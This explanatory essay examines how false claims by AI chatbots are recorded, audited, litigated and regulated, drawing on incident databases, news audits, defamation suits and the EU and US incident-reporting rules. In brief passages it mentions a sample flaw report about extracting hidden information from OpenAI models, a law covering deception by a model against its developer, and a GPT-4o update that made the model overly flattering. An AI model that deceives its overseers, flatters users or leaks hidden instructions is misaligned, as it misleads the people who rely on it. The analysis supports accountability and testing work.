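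Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 incidents in the AIAAIC database in May 2024, compared with 657 in the AI Incident Database. One AIAAIC entry covers the day in February 2024 when a bug made ChatGPT produce nonsense. Another, closer to a record of a false claim, covers comments on Alexei Navalny's death that Microsoft's Copilot made up and attributed to Vladimir Putin. The two databases shared only six data fields, including the title, date and developer, so combining their records took a lot of work.

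In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged duplicate records up to early September 2026 from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They also removed the monitor's records in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed to the harm. This left 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from the two hand-edited databases and 6,129 from the monitor alone. The monitor's headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how many harms it has recorded.

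AVID is better suited to an error that nobody has relied on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting forms and found that AVID's has between 13 and 19 fields, six of them compulsory. The database can list the affected models, but its form is short and has few compulsory fields, so a report may omit the exact snapshot or the number of runs.

### Court filings with invented citations

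Court records contain some of the best-documented false claims by language models. A lawyer asks an AI tool for precedents, the tool invents a case, and the lawyer cites it in a court filing. The opposing lawyers or the judge then look for the case and can't find it. The filing preserves the exact false claim and its date, the claim can be checked against law reports, and the ruling often describes the consequences.

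*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. At least nine concern errors in legal proceedings that people attributed to AI, including one in which an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on precedents that didn't exist. Only three of the nine incident titles include a product name (Claude Console, Westlaw CoCounsel and ChatGPT), and none includes a version.

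Charlotin's database is narrower and more systematic. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. For each decision, it lists the court, date, responsible party, AI tool if known, kind of invention and any penalty. A ruling is a stronger check than most registers can offer, but relying on rulings means the database may miss invented cases that nobody looks up, or that appear in documents the lawyer withdraws before the judge comments on them.

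Even a detailed court ruling rarely includes enough information to rerun the prompt. Judges see the finished document, usually without the conversation that produced it, and the lawyer may have edited the answer or combined it with others. An editor can verify that a cited case doesn't exist, but can't tell from the document alone whether the tool would produce the same citation again. The entry should therefore have the status "seen once", with the court document as evidence.

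### One record from start to finish

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days of criticism. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as *Incident 399*, with a two-line description of a scientific paper generator that "sometimes produced bad science" and blocked queries on certain topics and groups. The name Galactica appears only in the attached reports.

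The incident's three reports are an Ars Technica article, an MIT Technology Review article and a thread by a social media user. They help explain why Meta withdrew the demonstration. But the incident's own fields don't include a specific false statement, a source that contradicts one or a prompt, so someone who wants to test an error has to search the reports for an example. The word "sometimes" also leaves the error rate unclear, since it could mean one answer in three or one in 3,000.

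The labels add little to a catalogue of the model's errors. A machine classified the incident as false or misleading information that the AI produced unintentionally after release. The record lists Meta and Facebook as developers and, alongside minority groups, as harmed parties. The database's software suggests three similar incidents from 2017 and 2018, but they concern biased ratings of text and violent image captions, not false science.

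MIT is working on better labels, which would help people find records like this one but could not recover prompts that nobody saved. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared how eight language models and two expert reviewers classified incidents from the database.

Galactica would be easier to test than most withdrawn products because Meta also released the model for download. An editor could take a false statement from one of the articles, find a source that contradicts it and ask the downloaded model the question. The result would apply only to the downloaded model, because the demonstration may have had different settings.

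Public records often lack these details because reporting is voluntary and the databases rely mainly on published information, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The prompts and logs that would help explain a failure may be private. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. For a false answer, a log could also show which snapshot and system prompt were in use.

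### Why the counts are not error rates

A register can make a reliable chatbot look worse than an unreliable one. In an invented example, Chatbot A gives 100 million answers in a month, of which 1% are false, and Chatbot B gives five million, of which 10% are false. If one in every 100,000 false answers reaches the news and is recorded, the register will list ten errors for A and five for B, although A's error rate is a tenth of B's.

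A false accusation against a politician is more likely to make the news than a wrong date for a bridge, and an error in English is more likely to reach an English-speaking editor. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database's most common sources were all major American and British outlets, led by The Guardian with 143 reports. The United States accounted for 47% of the incidents in AIAAIC.

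An editor who tries to correct this can create a new distortion. While adding reports about manipulated videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton decided to work backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. A record's entry date can also mislead, because the same batch includes incidents dated 2020 and 2021.

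News reports don't always include such warnings. In TIME, Booth (2026) used the database's figures to report that AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. According to the OECD's page, incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, and neither shows whether the average answer has become more or less reliable.

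Even percentages within a register depend on what people choose to report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of failures involving AI agents, which are systems that can act through tools. Real harm occurred in 184 of them, or 38%. The share was 89% among the 202 attacks or accidents observed in real use, but 2% among the 285 weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. If researchers published another 285 such weaknesses with the same share of harm, the overall figure would fall to about 24% without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore do not use the registry to estimate failure rates.

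In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analyse 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They warn that neither source is likely to include harms that build up slowly, without a single triggering event. False claims can cause this kind of harm, since a wrong medical figure that slightly misleads a million people may never produce one identifiable event.

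The number of errors covered by a single record also varies. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put 570 prompts to ten chatbots, which repeated Russian disinformation in about a third of their answers. The AI Incident Database filed the whole audit as Incident 734. One incident number can therefore cover nearly 200 false answers or a single mistake in a lawyer's brief. Under its current rules, the database would normally class a study that reports only a general pattern as an "issue" rather than an incident.

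Companies do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the reports that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The low figure is unsurprising because these filings are for investors, but it shows why the public record depends so heavily on journalists and volunteers.

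### Sending one report to several companies

People who find an error often don't know where to report it. If several companies' models make the same mistake, they may have to complete a separate form for each company. The 12 forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a general text box.

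FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to replace this repeated work. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It works in four main stages:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question leads to guidance on contacting the proper authorities and stops the normal report.
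2. The form shows only the questions that fit those answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report can have up to 30.
3. The software turns the answers into a file that other computer systems can read. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.
4. The software suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. The reporter chooses from dozens of developers, public agencies and databases, and the software sends them the report by email or directly to their systems.

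Steps for reproducing the flaw, statistical evidence and a session identifier are all optional. The session identifier helps a provider find the conversation in its logs. For a false answer from a chatbot, it could be the most useful of the three, because it may let the provider look up the model snapshot and the system prompt.

A sample report published with the form shows how much a completed report can leave out. It describes a way to extract hidden information from OpenAI's models. It lists the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name that covered more than one snapshot, and the system as "ChatGPT, API, Playground", which combines three ways of reaching the model. Its only measure of how often the flaw occurs is the word "uncommon".

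Security researchers who tried early versions of the system worried that many reports with only slightly different prompts or answers would flood it. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning. A catalogue of errors could use such software too, if it kept the exact wording of every prompt.

FLARE-AI builds on coordinated flaw disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024. Organizers tried it at the security conference DEF CON the same year. Participants received documents describing what a model was supposed to do, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel. FLARE-AI accepts a much wider range of reports but leaves each recipient to judge them.

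Longpre and colleagues have not yet published results from live use, so it is unclear whether the form will lead to more reports or faster corrections. In trials of the prototype, security researchers reported real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for the model. Several organizations have agreed to receive reports.

### What an audit can measure

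Auditors put the same fixed set of questions to each chatbot and count every answer, including the correct ones, so they know the total number of answers and can compare the chatbots. If they gave the invented Chatbots A and B the same 500 representative questions, they would expect about five false answers from A and 50 from B. The number of users and the interests of journalists would no longer affect the result.

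In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published one of the largest audits of chatbot answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but this figure includes missing context and poor sourcing, which affected 31%. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, which is the closest result to a rate of false claims.

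NewsGuard's audits are narrower because they only test whether chatbots repeat falsehoods that are already circulating. In the June 2024 audit, NewsGuard gave each chatbot 57 prompts, presenting each of 19 false stories as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone trying to spread it. The 33% result therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong, since most of those contain no false story.

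Results for individual chatbots are also less precise than results based on all 570 answers, because each chatbot gave only 57. If one chatbot repeated the false story in 19 of its 57 answers, the 95% interval would be about 22% to 46%. The three prompts about each story are likely to get similar answers. If their correlation, $\rho$, were 0.5, the 57 answers would carry about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 19% to 52%. Comparing two chatbots prompt by prompt is more precise because both are tested on the same stories, but a small difference in their scores could still be due to chance.

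NewsGuard later repeated its test monthly with ten false claims, again in three versions. The share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share in which the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Excluding refusals, the error rate rose much less, from 26% to 35%. Much of the rise in false answers therefore came from chatbots answering questions that they would previously have refused.

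The claims also changed from month to month because NewsGuard wanted to test current falsehoods. This makes the audit more relevant, but a worse score may mean only that the newer claims were harder to recognize. Keeping some questions the same each month, as in the rotating set for retests, would help show whether the chatbots had got worse.

An audit finds only the errors its questions bring out. An auditor choosing 500 questions in advance is unlikely to include one about the legal precedent that a chatbot invents for a particular lawyer's case, and a score doesn't show who relied on a false answer or how it harmed them. User reports are better for finding such errors. An auditor can then test the reported claim on several chatbots and count how often it recurs.

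The results can go back into a catalogue only if the auditor publishes each question and answer with the details an entry needs. A reader can't tell from a score of 20% which answers were wrong, and so can't check whether a later update corrected them.

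## What accountability needs from the record

Entry ERR:214 gives a researcher enough information to repeat the test. It would be little use in court, because it doesn't show that the provider knew about the false date or that it harmed anyone. A regulator would want dated error rates for the version the public uses. A company that has built a product on the model mostly wants notice before the model changes.

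### Suing over a false answer

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out the court's three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show any damages.

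The first reason depended on the whole conversation. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the journalist's link to a lawsuit, and it produced the accusation only after further prompts. The journalist had also seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. A screenshot of the accusation alone would have omitted all of this.

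Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would make things up. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. That reasoning limits what a catalogue can prove, because even a thousand entries would show only that a provider knows its model makes false claims, which providers already admit in their disclaimers. A dated letter to the provider about one false claim is much better evidence of fault. Walters never asked OpenAI for a retraction, so he could not get punitive damages either.

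Later plaintiffs did complain first. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, many of them accusations of serious crimes. Google's legal department had already received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August. As a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. When he sued, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, suggested that continuing to publish after such warnings might be enough to prove this.

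In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept any reasonably conceivable allegation, so the ruling doesn't mean that Starbuck has proved anything. Neither side had given the court the letters, so Adams assumed that they might have listed the same 22 statements. An injured person should quote each false claim in every complaint and keep a copy with proof of delivery.

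Starbuck's evidence about the size of the audience shows how much can depend on the provider's records. The lawsuit's figure of 2,843,917 people came from Google's AI. Google objected that Starbuck was trusting the AI for this figure while accusing it of routinely inventing things. Adams let the figure stand for now as a possibility. Cataloguers should not accept it, just as they should not accept a chatbot's output about its own version.

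The list of 22 statements would also be hard to turn into catalogue entries. For simplicity, Adams refers to Bard, Gemini and Gemma together as "Google AI", so readers of the list can't tell which tool produced which statement. Which tool it was matters to Google's defence. According to Particle News' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*, Google said it could not reproduce many of the prompts in its consumer products and that Gemma is separate from the Gemini app.

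Another case depends on whether a false claim came back. The author James Keene is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the latest complaint, from 14 October. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence, that he complained to Google that month, and that an Overview repeated the claim on 15 June 2026. The complaint also covers different accusations in statements from July and September 2026.

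A catalogue would list the different accusations as separate entries. The repeated claim is the strongest evidence that Google failed to act on the complaint, since a letter about one falsehood gives limited warning of another. Different models may well have produced the 2025 and 2026 answers, which would matter to a researcher but less to Keene, who is suing over Google's conduct after the warning. Keene has not yet proved the allegations, and the two sides also dispute whether a disclaimer appeared with the Overviews.

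In Germany, two publishers won an order against Google within four months of first complaining. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* gives the dates. On 20 and 26 January 2026, searches that combined a publisher's name with the German word for a fraud scheme produced AI Overviews accusing it of dishonest practices. The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google's complaints address rejected the email the same day, so they resubmitted it through an online form. On 10 February, another search produced much the same accusations. In a preliminary injunction of 28 May, the court banned Google from repeating the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

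The publishers needed dated searches, a record of their complaint and the web pages that the Overviews cited, because some of the accusations appeared in none of those pages. They didn't need an error rate, but repeated searches helped. According to an English text of the judgment published by PPC Land (2026), other searches after the complaint returned a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Someone who had searched only once and seen that warning might have concluded that Google had corrected the error.

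The full text matters as well. PPC Land also reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a similar request from a group of surgeons because it found that the Overview was not false when read as a whole.

#### How many people saw it, and what it cost

In England, a claimant must show that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Tedone expects this to be difficult when answers vary from user to user and nobody knows how many people saw the false one. A recurrence rate could help. If 1,000 people asked a chatbot about someone and it made the false claim in seven of 20 test runs, about 350 people probably read it, with a 95% interval of 180 to 570. But only the provider knows how many people asked, and the test would have to use the same system those people used.

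Proving that an error caused financial losses requires another kind of evidence. The solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that an AI Overview invented a lawsuit against it by Minnesota's attorney general. Customers cancelled contracts and the company wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. To prove that the Overview caused the cancellations, the company needs its customers' emails or testimony, because rerunning the search can't show why they cancelled.

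### Correcting personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have mistakes corrected, whether or not the mistakes harm their reputation. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb used it to complain about a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a public figure. OpenAI had said it could block certain answers but could not correct the date, and noyb objected that blocking would also hide accurate information about the person.

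In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted murderer. The answer also included true details, such as his home town. ChatGPT had since gained web search and no longer gave the same answer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model.

For a complaint like this, one transcript is enough to show that the chatbot gave inaccurate data. Checking a correction takes more work. If the chatbot now refuses to answer questions about the person, the provider has probably added a filter. If it gives the right answer with search on and the old one with search off, the correction comes from the web pages rather than the model. An authority would therefore need to retest the chatbot as a catalogue's editor would.

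### Which errors a provider must report

Newer AI laws require some companies to report incidents to the authorities, but their thresholds are far above a wrong date. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

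- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury, as well as certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involve something like help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar threshold but allows only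 72 hours.

In a recent lawsuit, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT delayed treatment until the pastor had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

| False claim | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong opening date for a bridge | No | No |
| A false accusation against a living person | Possibly, if it breaches a law such as the GDPR | No |
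| Medical advice that leads to a serious illness | Yes, if the provider can establish the link | No |

Even if bad medical advice injured 60 people, California's SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the advice would not fit any of the kinds of catastrophic risk the law lists. Reports that do qualify won't provide a public catalogue either, since SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

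The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for more detail, including the model involved, the chain of events and a root cause analysis. It also asks them to keep this documentation for at least five years. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not yet described how companies should carry out the root cause analysis or what information they should use.

Regulators will therefore rarely hear about ordinary false claims through these laws. To find out whether a chatbot often gives a wrong medicine dose, they would need an audit with a known number of questions, along with the version that answered them and the dates when that version was available to the public. Chatbot providers most often leave out the version and the dates.

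### What businesses and researchers need

A company that uses a model to answer its customers needs to know whether the model still does that job, and has little interest in a general list of errors. Chishti and colleagues give the example of a programming assistant. A company might require that at least 95% of the assistant's database code passes the tests, that all its structured output has the right format, and that its code has no security violations. Each test log includes the model's identifier and the time, so the company can later connect a new failure to an update.

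When a provider announces a new version and keeps the old one running, a company can test both before switching. It can't hold back a silent update, which is already serving customers when the first test fails. The company can then only change its prompts, rework its procedures or switch to another system. Release notes are of limited help because they usually describe general improvements, not the changes that would break a particular product. The most useful warning for a business would be advance notice of the date of a change and the parts of the system it affects.

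Researchers need the full test conditions and all the answers, but they usually don't need advance warning. They also don't need a victim's name or proof that the company received a letter, and an editor may have good reason to keep both out of the public entry.

### Who should keep the record

A provider could answer several of these questions from its own logs. The logs could show the snapshot, the system prompt, and how many people asked about the same person, a number outsiders can only estimate. In the Georgia case, Walters complained that OpenAI would not say whether it had done anything to stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

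Privacy is the most serious problem with requiring providers to keep the record, because the logs also contain users' questions about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Keeping every conversation for years in case one includes a false claim would be disproportionate. A provider could delete most logs after a few months but keep any conversation that someone has complained about. It could also search the remaining logs itself and release only a count, such as "412 answers contained this claim in October".

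Storage is a weaker objection. A 300-word answer takes about two kilobytes, so a billion would take about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Uploaded files and search results would add much more, but the main expense would probably be the staff who search the logs, judge the claims and remove personal details.

A provider also has an interest in finding few errors. It could search for the exact wording of a complaint and miss every paraphrase, or classify a persistent error as a random one. An independent auditor could repeat the search on a sample. But even honestly kept logs won't always explain an error. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model overly flattering. OpenAI had all the records but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

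Legal risk may be the strongest reason for companies not to keep a list. Evidence that a publisher knew of an error and refused to acknowledge it can support a finding of actual malice, as Adams notes, so a list of known but uncorrected false claims could become the plaintiff's best evidence. But the Georgia court gave OpenAI credit for its efforts to reduce errors, and a record of prompt corrections could help a provider in the same way. Lawmakers could also reduce the risk. US federal courts already bar plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, and a similar rule could protect a provider that logs an error and corrects it quickly, though it should not protect one that logs the error and does nothing.

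The best arrangement is probably for the provider to keep the logs and version history, and for an independent editor to check the claims, run the tests and publish the results. The time of the conversation, or a session identifier, would link the editor's results to the provider's records.

### Repeating a falsehood about a person

Unlike an entry about a bridge, an entry about a living person can spread the accusation it is meant to correct. Court records already do this. Adams lists all 22 alleged statements about Starbuck in a public court opinion, and the Munich court could not ban the accusations against the publishers without spelling them out (LG München I, 2026).

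The law usually protects judges who repeat an accusation in a ruling, and often protects people who report the ruling accurately. An editor who publishes an accusation from a private chat has less protection, even if the editor labels it false. A search engine may show the accusation without the correction, and a later model may learn to associate the accused person's name with the crime. In Europe, the GDPR would also apply to the catalogue.

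For private individuals, the public entry can therefore leave out the name and the details: "In nine of 20 runs, a chatbot falsely stated that a living person had a criminal conviction." The editors would keep the full record in a restricted file and give it to the person concerned, the provider or a court. They could publish a hash of the file, as they would for unpublished wordings. If the person has already gone public, or a court has ruled, the editors could ask for consent to add the name.

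Readers can't repeat the test without the name, so a second editor or an outside auditor should rerun it from the restricted file, and the entry should record that they did. This is weaker than letting anyone check, but the person's privacy matters more than readers' convenience.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws and codes often require a company to document or test a model again after a "material" or "substantial" change, usually without defining how large that is. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

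| Trigger | What would set it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing or another part around the model | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

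The component trigger would be the most useful for a catalogue of errors. If Example Chat began to answer 1932 the day after its provider changed the search tool, the editor of ERR:214 would know where to look for the cause. The drift trigger would probably miss the correction, because one changed answer in a set of 1,000 prompts is only 0.1%, far too small to distinguish from chance. The editor could use a notice of drift to decide when to retest, but not to identify which entries had changed.

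Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object that the triggers would raise costs, expose them to more audits and slow their updates. They reply that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to disclose changes and test again. The comparison is partly fair, but a chatbot's provider may change a filter several times in a week, and a separate notice for each change could make the important ones hard to find. A dated log that anyone can search would be easier to use.

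A provider could also game fixed thresholds by keeping its answers steady on the official prompts while they change on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the official prompts and giving some private prompts to trusted outsiders, though they accept that this would only reduce the problem. The triggers also work poorly for downloadable models, because other companies can modify those models after release.

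### Permission to test

Disclosure rules are of limited use if outsiders aren't allowed to check the results. Abraham and Bucknall show that six of nine providers have terms that may restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which they might apply to benchmarking.

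The five broader clauses probably wouldn't cover most catalogues, because a volunteer who asks a chatbot about bridges isn't building a competing product. The risk is greater for a researcher at a rival company. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Even a small risk of losing an account can discourage testing, because the editor could no longer retest any entry that depends on it.

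Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Providers could object that their terms protect them from competitors who copy a model's answers while claiming to do research. The conditions on purpose and method partly address this concern, and a limit on the number of requests would also help.

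The condition about commercial purposes could exclude some of the most useful testers. NewsGuard is a company, most newspapers are businesses, and a hospital's software supplier has a commercial reason to check a model for dangerous advice. A better rule might protect any tester, commercial or not, who publishes the results and doesn't use the answers to train a competing model.

The timing of the notice also matters. If testers had to send their questions to the provider before the first run, the provider could patch the model for those questions alone. Notice after the tests but before publication would let the provider dispute a result or correct a harmful claim without letting it prepare for the test.
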